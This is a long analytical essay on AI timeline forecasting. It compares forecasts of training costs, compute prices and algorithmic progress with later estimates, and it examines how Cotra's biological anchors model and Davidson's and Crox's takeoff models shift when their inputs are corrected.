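If the three errors are independent, adding the variances of their logs gives an 80% interval of roughly $205 million to $750 million. Epoch AI itself has used figures from across that interval for GPT-4.5. Its newsletter estimating the cost of Grok 4 gives $200 million in a worked example and slightly less than $500 million in a footnote.

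OpenAI's largest training run in 2024 is usually estimated to have cost about $400 million, or some 6% of the roughly $7 billion the company spent on compute that year. Press reports based on investor documents gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and a $1 billion charge for research computing, which OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion of research computing. If the period were four years, research computing would be $4 billion and the largest run's share would be smaller. The documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter are projections.

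Final training runs also account for a minority of research and development (R&D) compute spending at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those disclosures with the estimated cost of the companies' released models. They estimated that final runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model whose cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

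OpenAI spent about ten times as much on R&D computing as on final runs, well above the factor of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues assumed. But they were estimating compute for developing one model, while a company's R&D budget also pays for basic research and models that it never releases. Idle chips and failed jobs also waste more money in experiments than in a final run, so the ratio in FLOP is probably lower than the ratio in dollars.

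The ratio matters to anyone who forecasts willingness to spend from company budgets. For the years after 2025, Cotra estimated how much a company would spend on a whole project and assumed that this would be 2 to 10 times the compute cost of the final training run. OpenAI's figures are at or above the top of that range. Total spending has also kept growing. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Treating the 2026 figure as the cost of a single training run would overstate that cost by a large factor.

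### What forecasters expected

Two sets of forecasts are specific enough to check. Cotra made the first in 2020 and updated some of it in August 2022. The second comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* matched the tournament's questions to the inputs of Cotra's model. About thirty superforecasters had answered each of these questions.

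| Quantity | Superforecasters' median, 2022 | Cotra | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million by end of 2024 | $1 billion in 2025 | about $400 million (2024), about $500 million (2025) |
| FLOP per dollar | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ in 2023 |
| Time for the price of computing to halve | 4.1 years (2024–2050) | 2.5 years (2025–2100) | 1.7 years (since 2023) |
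| Time for spending on the largest run to double | 8.4 years (2024–2050) | 2.5 years (from 2025) | 7 to 10 months (recent trends) |

The superforecasters' figure for the largest run was too low by a factor of about 11. It was out of date less than five months after the tournament closed, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which had cost $40 million to train by the amortised method. According to Hadshar's summary of the forecasters' reasoning, those with low forecasts took current costs, which one argument put at a stable $10 million or so, and applied a modest multiplier. That starting figure was already too low by at least a factor of four, which accounts for more than half of the error on a log scale.

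Cotra's forecast of $1 billion, made five years ahead, was about twice the estimated cost of Grok 4. She based it on the cash available to companies like Google and on a 2018 OpenAI analysis, which found that the largest training runs were doubling in size every 3.6 months. Later work with more data put the doubling time at about six months, so the trend she started from was too steep. She also thought it quite likely that someone would complete an $80 million run by the end of 2021, but no publicly announced model had cost that much even two years later, according to Cottier and colleagues' amortised figures. In 2022, after technology shares fell, she lowered her probability of a billion-dollar run by 2025, which was a change in the right direction.

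Differences in wording account for part of the gap between the two forecasts. Cotra's date was a year later, and she expected the most expensive run to be an unreleased one, which she thought might cost 2 to 8 times as much as the largest public run. The tournament's question also counted unreleased runs, but the forecasters never mentioned them. Multiplying $35 million by 8 gives $280 million, close to Cotra's conservative estimate of $300 million. It seems that wording could explain a several-fold difference, but the superforecasters would still have been far below the later estimate for the question they actually answered.

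For FLOP per dollar, wording explains more of the gap between the forecasts. The tournament asked about a processor's retail price at launch, whereas Cotra allowed for the discounts of two to three times that big companies get. She had only recently corrected her 2020 figure, which used an older chip, ignored discounts and assumed that training used a third of a chip's rated speed, when developers were by then reaching about half. The corrections all came from checking facts about the present, and together they changed her figure by a factor of between 6 and 13. Even so, Epoch AI's estimate of FLOP per dollar for 2023 was already higher than both forecasts for later years, and it lay outside the superforecasters' 90% interval. Some superforecasters had used old data and unknowingly predicted future prices above current ones.

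The last two rows of the table are harder to score, because a few years of data cannot refute a forecast of an average over decades. Both Cotra and the superforecasters expected spending growth to slow after the mid-2020s, but Epoch AI's figures do not yet show a slowdown. Chip prices are a less steady guide, because performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A three-year trend therefore depends a good deal on its start date.

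### The tournament's wider record

Training cost was one of 172 questions, of which the organisers could check 38 by 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress. On four measures of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field had given them 24.6%. One of the four was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance.

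The forecasters overestimated progress in clean energy, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million. Adjusting every forecast toward faster progress would therefore have improved the AI forecasts but made these worse. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

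Individual participants were no more accurate than two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecasts were much more accurate than individual ones, but still no more accurate than extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit mechanical rules. Training cost changes quickly, so assuming no change would have produced a very inaccurate forecast.

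Extending the trend would have predicted GPT-4.5's cost well. Multiplying GPT-4's $40 million by 2.4 a year for two years gives $230 million, or about $460 million at rental prices, which is close to the $400 million estimate. Forecasters in the tournament could not have made this calculation, because they had no way to look up GPT-4's cost or a growth rate fitted to data through 2023. This suggests that better records of the training runs of the time would have helped them more than better judgement about the future.

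### GPT-5 and the limits of the trend

Until 2025, each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5.

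The explanation lies in the two stages of training. In *pre-training*, a model learns to predict huge quantities of text, and in *post-training*, it practises particular skills, such as following instructions or solving maths problems. Pre-training once used about a hundred times as much computation as post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train models to reason at length before answering, which made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could then get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training give the same performance as $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old post-training.

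OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, compute for experiments and suitable training data, and was losing ground to rivals, especially Anthropic in programming. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Forecasts of its research budget and its next training run could therefore have been wrong in opposite directions in the same year.

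GPT-5 also showed that the best model need not come from the largest training run. Meta's very large Llama 4 Behemoth likewise did not clearly outperform smaller competitors. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, whereas growth of 5 times a year in the largest runs would have meant a 56-fold increase. A timeline model based only on the largest affordable run would have been wrong about the cause of progress in those years.

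Epoch AI expected the break to be temporary. Developers were multiplying post-training compute by ten every few months, a pace they could not sustain once post-training made up a large part of total training compute. Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, but said a shortage of good data might prevent this. It also said that training compute is getting harder to define. If a large model generates the training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's compute should include the large model's.

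A limit on the length of training runs may cause another break in the growth of training compute. Epoch AI found that training runs for frontier language models have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. If the trend continues, runs will reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). If they then stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, but each run would then need more capital.

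### Algorithmic progress

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. She expected the computation needed for a fixed result to halve every 2 to 3.5 years. The superforecasters' answers implied a halving time of 1.6 years, although their question covered only image recognition up to 2030. Nearly all later estimates for language models give shorter halving times than both, and they vary more than the estimates of any other cost input.

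To measure it, a researcher needs each model's release date, its training compute and a score for its ability. One method fixes a level of ability and follows the smallest amount of compute with which anyone has reached it. The other fits a formula to all the models together, which in its simplest form is:

**score = a × log₁₀(compute) + b × years**

Suppose ten times as much compute adds 10 points (*a* = 10) and each year of better methods adds 5 points at the same compute (*b* = 5). A year of better methods then has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(*b*/*a*) = 10^0.5, or about 3.2, so efficiency improves about 3.2 times a year. But newer leading models are usually larger too, so the data contain few cases that separate *a* from *b*.

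Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) reviews estimates of algorithmic progress. The standard figure, 3 times a year for pre-training between 2012 and 2023, comes from Ho and colleagues (2024). In 2025, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also estimated 3, while another study by Ho and colleagues got 6 by its main method and 10 or 20 by two others. The highest estimate is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* is at the low end, with about 1.6.

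| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | mostly pre-training | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | mostly pre-training | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI, 2025 | models of 2023–2025, with post-training | 16× or 60× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | all training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
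| Gundlach, 2026 | fixed data and model size | 1.6× | none |

(The first three ranges are 95% intervals, the third of them taken across families of models. The next two are 80% ranges that the writers chose by judgement. Scher's is for his own expectation of 20× over the following year.)

Timelines depend heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If training compute grows fivefold each year, closing a gap of 9 orders of magnitude takes 10 years with algorithmic progress of 1.6 times a year, under 8 years with 3 times, just over 5 with 10 times, and about three and a half with 60 times.

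Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers average. Scher's MIRI post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* calculates a separate rate for each level of ability. The median of those rates is 16× per year, while a weighted mean of their logs, with weights Scher chose himself, gives 60×. A few models can have an enormous effect on such figures. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used perhaps a fifth of the training compute. If a fivefold gain every month continued for a year, the total gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million. Scher acknowledged in the post's discussion that leaving out proprietary models, because they lacked good compute estimates, is a weakness, though he thought it more likely to make his estimate too low than too high.

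Ho's formulas, which are fitted to all models at once, assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Ho reports Parker Whitfill's argument that the true rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than the estimate, and calls the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

The rate also depends on how hard the task is. Cotra expected progress to be faster on narrow tasks with a clear score than towards transformative AI, since many researchers can work directly on the score. She therefore lengthened the halving times of 13 to 16 months that she had found for such tasks. Experiments on language models suggest an opposite effect, where hard tasks show faster gains because they need larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared how much compute was needed to train small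 models with old and new designs to the same accuracy. A modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The same invention will therefore show a smaller gain when tested on an easy task that a small model can do.

Extending those curves to 10²³ FLOP gave a total efficiency gain of roughly 22,000 times, or 2.23 times a year. Most of it came from the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary from the same MIT group, reports that improvements that helped equally at every scale together added less than a factor of ten. The extrapolation is long, since none of the experiments used more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and it leaves out post-training. Gundlach's later figure of 1.6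 times a year is even lower, but it holds data and model size constant and so excludes two of the main ways developers have improved efficiency.

Better data may account for much of the rest. Epoch AI's review gives the example of *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of its training compute. Distillation helps a company that is trying to catch up, and MIRI's figure measures this kind of progress. It helps a developer at the frontier much less, because there is no better model to copy. Timeline models estimate when somebody will first reach a new level of ability, so using a rate of 16 or 60 times a year would probably make their dates too early.

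Ho's own best guess is 10 times a year, but he says it might change with what he had for breakfast. Agreement between sources is not much reassurance either, because they can measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, lists three figures of 3 to 4 times a year, from Epoch AI, Amodei and an earlier paper by Gundlach and colleagues. Epoch AI's figure measures training compute, while the Gundlach paper's starts from the falling price of using AI models and subtracts the fall in hardware prices.

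If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, algorithmic progress depends partly on the growth of training compute, though timeline models usually treat the two as separate factors. A modeller who expects spending on training to level off in the 2030s would also have to assume slower algorithmic progress in those years.

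## What happened to timeline models when their inputs were corrected?

When researchers put new inputs into two well-known timeline models, the forecast date moved forty years later in Cotra's model and about eleven years earlier in Tom Davidson's. The researchers all thought they were using better information, so it matters which inputs moved the dates and how good the evidence for them was.

### Cotra's six anchors

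Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Nobody had trained one, so she used the human brain and its evolution as reference points, or "biological anchors". Her central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and she assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times that.

Three of Cotra's six anchors start from a network of that size. As *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* explains, she used results from machine learning to estimate how many data points such a network would need, then multiplied by the computation per data point. The computation per data point depends on the *horizon*, which is how much experience the model needs before it can tell whether it did well. If a few seconds are enough, as in predicting the next word, the total is about 10³¹ FLOP. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second,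 that is around 30 million years of experience, though many copies of the model can gather it at once. Lengthening the horizon from seconds to hours or days multiplies the total by about 3,000, and lengthening it to years multiplies it by about 3,000 again.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median, with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | computation in a human brain during childhood | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
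| Short horizon | brain-sized network, feedback within seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, feedback over years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | brain-sized network, feedback over hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | brain-sized network, feedback over years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

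(The other 10% is the weight that Cotra kept for a requirement far above all of these.)

The anchors below the medium-horizon one have 35% of the weight, so the mixture's median is close to the medium-horizon figure. This is why, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, removing the other five anchors hardly changes the model's estimates.

Cotra then calculated how much computation a developer could afford each year. For 2025 she assumed a training run costing $1 billion at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which gives 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After that, she assumed the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. Spending would double about every two years until 2040 and then grow more slowly, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a limit she based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Algorithmic progress would halve the computation required every 2 to 3.5 years, up to a maximum total reduction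 that she estimated at about a factor of 1,000 by 2100 for the medium-horizon anchor.

The probability for each year is the share of the distribution of compute requirements that a developer can afford. Cotra's best guesses gave 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She put her own median at 2050, then moved it to 2040 in August 2022.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten credits Cotra with predicting the size of the largest model of 2025 almost exactly. Her forecast of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP is close to the 5 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, but only because two errors offset each other. Grok 4 cost about $500 million, half what she had assumed, and each dollar bought about 2.5 times as much computation as she had expected. In 2022 she raised her estimate for 2025 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. With the $1 billion run she had originally assumed, that gives 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly eight times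 the estimate for Grok 4. Correcting only one of two offsetting errors can make a forecast less accurate.

### The superforecasters' inputs

Hadshar replaced the growth assumptions in Cotra's model with forecasts from the 2022 tournament. The tournament had no question about the compute requirement, so Hadshar left that input as Cotra had set it. For the "most aggressive" version, Hadshar set all the replaced inputs to the end of the superforecasters' 90% ranges that makes AI arrive sooner, and for the "most conservative" version, to the opposite end.

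| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guesses | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Most of the forty-year delay came from the superforecasters' prediction that spending would grow slowly, and the second-largest part came from their prediction that the price of computing would fall more slowly. Both trends have so far been much faster than they predicted, so the model's result of 2090 shows how it responds to slow growth and is poor evidence about when AI will arrive.

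The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but only on a narrow task. Hadshar therefore tested an adjustment like Cotra's, which lengthened their halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years, but it did not significantly change the output.

The superforecasters did not believe even these slower dates. With their median inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance that somebody can afford the necessary computation by 2070. When the organisers asked directly about transformative AI by 2070, the median answer was 3.75%. Part of the gap comes from the survey's definition, which required world output to rise more than 15% in a single year. For AI that could cheaply replace all human labour, the superforecasters gave 13%. Accepting both the 35% and the 3.75% means believing that an economic transformation by 2070 is only about 11% likely even if the computation becomes affordable.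 More probably, the superforecasters rejected Cotra's computation requirement, which is consistent with their comments during the tournament.

Their direct answers are not a secure standard either. The same people gave a 3% chance of growth above 15% by 2100, although any year before 2070 is also before 2100, so the later deadline should be at least as likely. About 26% of them thought AGI at least 50% likely by 2070, while 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any mental work that people can do, though definitions differ.)

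### Davidson adds automated research

In Cotra's model, growth in computing and algorithms does not depend on how capable AI already is. Davidson's model, introduced in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), allows AI to speed up the research that improves it. He defined AGI as AI that can readily perform 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means organisations could profitably adapt the AI to a task within a year if they made it a priority.

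He assumes that full automation requires 10³⁶ effective FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. In his central estimate, going from automating 1% of tasks to 20% takes a 100-fold increase in effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes a further 10,000-fold increase. He weights tasks by how much people earned from them in 2020.

The model then simulates progress over time, with money, human researchers and AI all contributing to research on chips and algorithms. Each doubling of the inputs to software research produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency, which makes algorithms about 2.4 times as efficient. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more research tasks, and the added research input makes effective compute grow faster. The model also assumes that once AI can do about 6% of all economic tasks and 20% of AI research tasks, investors notice the possible profits and spend far more.

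According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this feedback brought the median forward from 2053 in Cotra's model to 2043. With the interactive version's default settings, full automation arrives around 2040. The simulation allows a year for new chip designs to reach production, but it makes the date earlier by including no delay for training and deploying AI and by assuming that AI is used for a task as soon as it can do it.

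### Crox's update

In 2025 John Crox replaced two of Davidson's inputs. The first was the growth of effective compute. Davidson's settings gave about 2.5 times a year, but Epoch AI's data showed roughly 12 times, with training compute growing four to five times a year and algorithmic efficiency about three times. Crox then changed the estimate of how much AI research the systems of late 2024 could already automate, which lowered the requirement for full automation.

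| Inputs replaced | Full automation |
|---|---|
| none | 2040 |
| growth trends only | late 2034 |
| present automation only | 2032 |
| both | late 2028 |

The effects of the two changes overlap. The growth trends bring the date forward by about five years if Crox applies them first, but by only about three if he lowers the requirement first, because a lower requirement takes less growth to reach. He attributes about half of the total change to the growth trends. In the table, their share is between a quarter and a half.

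The larger change is less well supported. Crox's central estimate was that systems such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. He put those systems at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP and used Davidson's curve to calculate that full automation would take 2 × 10³², a factor of 5,000 below Davidson's 10³⁶.

Nobody had measured the 2.5%. Crox supported it with tests in which AI systems matched human experts on research engineering tasks lasting up to a few hours, and with interviews in which researchers expected software engineering to account for most early automation. He called the figure hard to ground empirically, thought anything from 1% to 10% plausible, and acknowledged that a true value of 0.25% or 15% would change the forecast substantially. His calculation also assumes that Davidson's curve has the right shape, so that a guess about the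 first few percent of tasks determines how far off full automation is.

For his final forecast, Crox left the interactive model and built three scenarios in a spreadsheet, where he could slow the growth trends as costs rose. The central scenario reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028, the aggressive one in 2026 and the conservative one in 2035. His overall mean of 2030 matches the average of those dates. The conservative scenario starts from 1% automation, assumes eight orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% rather than six, and slows the growth of training compute and algorithmic efficiency to a factor of 1.5 a year each.

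The feedback that distinguishes Davidson's model from Cotra's, in which AI speeds up research, matters surprisingly little in the central scenario. Crox found that AI would have enough effective compute for nearly full automation around 2029 even without this feedback, and that the feedback brings the date forward by only one or two years. Davidson's feedback brought the date forward by ten years when the trends were slow, but it has less effect when effective compute grows 12-fold a year because the wait is already much shorter.

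### How much of the error was algorithmic progress?

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used Crox's work to explain why Cotra's date had been too late. He compared the yearly growth factors in the old models with Epoch AI's figures and concluded that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of computing but far too low on algorithmic progress. They estimated that it grew 1.3 times a year, while Epoch AI estimated 3.0.

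One number in his explanation is wrong. He writes that the old models had AI improving 3.6 times a year, compared with 10.7 times in reality. But 3.6 is also Epoch AI's figure for the growth of computation alone, before any algorithmic progress, and the old inputs give a much lower product. Cotra's two-year doubling of spending is growth of 1.41 times a year, and her 2.5-year halving of prices is 1.32 times:

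**1.41 × 1.32 × 1.3 ≈ 2.4**

(With the 2.5-year doubling time that Hadshar used for Cotra's spending, the product is 2.3. Davidson's settings also give about 2.4 before his small improvements in hardware.)

The difference affects how much of the error comes from algorithmic progress. On a log scale, the correction to algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the 3.0-fold increase from 3.6 to 10.7, but just over half of the 4.4-fold increase from 2.4 to 10.7. The rest of the larger increase comes from computation, which grew by a factor of 3.6 a year rather than 1.9.

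Alexander attributes part of the shortfall in forecast computation to longer training runs, which he says the old models ignored. That does not quite fit Cotra's model, because she multiplied the cost of a run by the FLOP that each dollar buys. Her model therefore treats a longer run as a more expensive one, and she underestimated how fast the cost would grow.

His essay describes a gap of twelve orders of magnitude between the largest model of 2020 and AGI. Dividing that gap by constant growth rates gives a rough idea of what each correction does:

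| Growth rates corrected | Yearly growth | Years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.4× | 31 | 2051 |
| computation only | 4.7× | 18 | 2038 |
| algorithmic progress only | 5.6× | 16 | 2036 |
| both | 10.7× | 12 | 2032 |

The uncorrected row is close to Cotra's actual median. Growth of 3.6 times a year would have given 2042, which is further evidence that she did not use that rate.

Correcting algorithmic progress alone recovers 15 of the 19 years between the first and last rows, and correcting computation alone recovers 13. The first result seems to support Alexander's view that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the model very close. But whichever error a critic fixes first will appear to account for most of the gap, because speeding up a slow trend saves more years than speeding up a fast one.

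### Would one correction have rescued the model?

The simple division leaves out Cotra's ceiling on algorithmic progress. At 3.0 times a year, algorithms would reach the medium-horizon anchor's limit, a factor of 1,000, in a little over six years. Computation would have to close the other nine orders of magnitude, which at Cotra's growth rate of 1.9 times a year takes until about 2053. With this ceiling, faster algorithmic progress would hardly have changed her central date. The ceiling may also explain why Hadshar found that a much longer halving time made little difference.

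To get the earlier date, a modeller would therefore also have had to raise the limit on how far algorithms can improve. That would have been reasonable, since a limit meant to last eighty years is too low if algorithms can reach it in six. But it is a second correction, separate from the one to how fast algorithms improve.

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox enters Epoch AI's numbers. With Epoch AI's growth trends alone, Crox got late 2034. He got the earlier dates by also lowering the compute requirement by almost four orders of magnitude. Alexander uses this case to show the importance of growth rates, but the result depends just as much on the compute requirement.

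The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had argued years earlier that the requirement was the main point of disagreement. His essay *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (an OOM is an order of magnitude) asks what people could build with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more computation, and how likely it is that the result would include transformative AI. This reduces Cotra's requirement distribution to one question that readers can answer without her spreadsheet. Her weights imply a probability of about one half. A reader who answers 90% will expect transformative AI much sooner, even with Cotra's growth rates. When Kokotajlo replaced her inputs with ones he found more plausible, his median was around 2030, and the requirement accounted for the largest part of the difference. Hadshar likewise notes that with a low enough requirement, even the superforecasters' slow growth rates are consistent with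 very short timelines.

Marius Hobbhahn's version of Cotra's model, made about two years after hers, also gave an early date, but for different reasons. Its best-guess median was 2036. He used algorithmic halving times of 1.3 to 1.6 years, or growth of at most 1.7 times a year, well below the 3.0 in Alexander's comparison. The rest of the shift to an earlier date came from assuming that a transformative model needs fewer operations per second than a brain, and from giving less weight to the evolution and genome anchors. He also assumed that computing would get cheaper more slowly than Cotra expected, which he later thought was probably a mistake.

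Cotra's model can thus produce a date in the 2030s through faster algorithms, more computation, a lower compute requirement or a mix of these. If transformative AI arrived in 2033, no one could tell from the date alone which of these corrections had been right.

### Would ranges have helped?

Hobbhahn complained that Cotra had used single values for growth rates, which suggests giving each rate a distribution instead. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* agrees that this might have revealed algorithmic progress as a crucial input and put more probability on very early dates. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as those Alexander now considers typical.

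The evidence available to Cotra in 2020 put the halving time for various tasks at 13 to 36 months, which gives dates from 2042 to 2052 in the twelve-order calculation. Using that range would have warned readers that the early 2040s were possible, but it would still have missed the early 2030s, because Epoch AI's later rate of 3.0 times a year is a halving time of under eight months. To include the early 2030s, Cotra would have had to make the range much wider than the studies did, on the grounds that they covered narrow tasks and only a few years of modern AI.

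People can also misjudge which way uncertainty moves a forecast. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* criticised the single values too, and argued that computing prices would fall more slowly than Cotra assumed, making the corrected forecast wider and later. A reader replied that a wider distribution also has a thicker early tail, so the argument should raise one's probability of AGI by 2030. The price of computing has recently fallen faster than Cotra assumed, which favours the reader's view.

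### Yudkowsky's objection to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky's criticism would apply even if every input were correct. He thought Cotra's parameters might not describe the first AGI. If somebody builds it with a method that doesn't yet exist, the number of examples needed to train a giant network of today's type doesn't help predict when it will arrive. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with electricity: nobody would forecast AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts just because a human brain runs on about 20 watts.

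Karnofsky answered that the model is useful as a soft upper bound. Cotra had argued that by the time a developer can afford to train one enormous network, somebody will plausibly have built transformative AI by that route or a cheaper one. New methods would then make AI arrive earlier than the model's date. Karnofsky responded to the point about watts by saying that AI had improved steadily with more computation, whereas nobody had found a similar relationship with power use.

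This defence works only if the enormous network would succeed once built. Yudkowsky thought it probably would not. He expected the exact design of OpenAI's GPT models, trained with the techniques of the time, to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at roughly the level he imagined for GPT-4. Language models have since gone far past GPT-4, which counts against the spirit of that prediction. But besides enlarging the design, developers trained models to reason at length before answering, a change that is hard to express as a steady rate of algorithmic progress.

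Alexander considers reasoning too small a change to count as the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected, and points out that progress has mostly stayed smooth and measurable. This is debatable, because GPT-5 outperformed a predecessor that had probably used more training compute. Either way, Yudkowsky's broader conclusion that AGI would come before 2050 did not depend on a new paradigm. He argued that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, people would probably find something better first. Alexander thinks deep learning turned out to be fast enough.

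The bounding interpretation also makes the model harder to test, because the arrival of AGI in 2032 would not contradict an upper bound of 2050. Cotra recommended reading the output as a rough central estimate, because other obstacles, such as data shortages and the time needed for safety testing, could delay AGI, while new methods could bring it sooner. On that reading, arrival in 2032 would be unlikely under her model.

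### Were the inputs chosen to fit an answer?

Yudkowsky also suspected that the date had come before the model. He cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put human-level AI about thirty years away, and noted that Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050. In his view, the report's model had "tunable underdetermined parameters" that made such a result easy to reach.

Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that his own median was forty years away, while several people who had studied the same report expected fifteen years or less, so the method did not commit anyone to a particular date. This is a good defence against the charge that the model always gives thirty years, but it also confirms that readers can get very different dates from it. Past forecasts are inconclusive. A reader who fitted a line to them found that it did not follow Platt's law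 well, but after he dropped all forecasts beyond 2100, a choice he called arbitrary, the fit looked passable and the median forecast was 25 years ahead.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten made a similar argument against Alexander's retrospective. The commenter suggested that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the result sounded reasonable again, without intending to deceive. Her employer, Open Philanthropy, had its position in the field to consider, since Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* described it as probably holding most of the money in AI safety. The commenter's main evidence was Cotra's 2022 update, which shortened her timelines when opinion around her was also moving toward shorter ones. She attributed the update largely to further thought and conversation rather than to events.

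Someone, apparently Alexander, replied that Cotra had little freedom on algorithmic progress because only one suitable study existed, and that her date would have been far too late even without her cautious adjustment. The twelve-order calculation supports only part of this. The date would have been about 2044 if she had used the study's 16-month halving time unchanged, so her adjustment moved it roughly seven years later, which is over a third of the error. She herself saw "massive room for judgment" in that step.

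None of this proves that she tuned the inputs. She published the spreadsheet, named the input she had studied least and invited readers to change it. Someone protecting a chosen answer would be less likely to do that. The charge is also nearly impossible to refute, because a critic can bring it against any forecast that sounds moderate. Yudkowsky also raised it with Kokotajlo, asking what the method added if it could produce 2030 as easily as 2050. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that intuition was still central.

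### Agreement with current opinion

Alexander notes that Crox's date of 2030 matches the current mood among people who follow AI. The suspicion about Cotra applies here too, since matching the mood of the time doesn't verify a date, whether in 2020 or 2026. Crox picked 2.5% from a plausible range of 1% to 10% when, as he wrote, more and more people in the field expected AGI within a few years.

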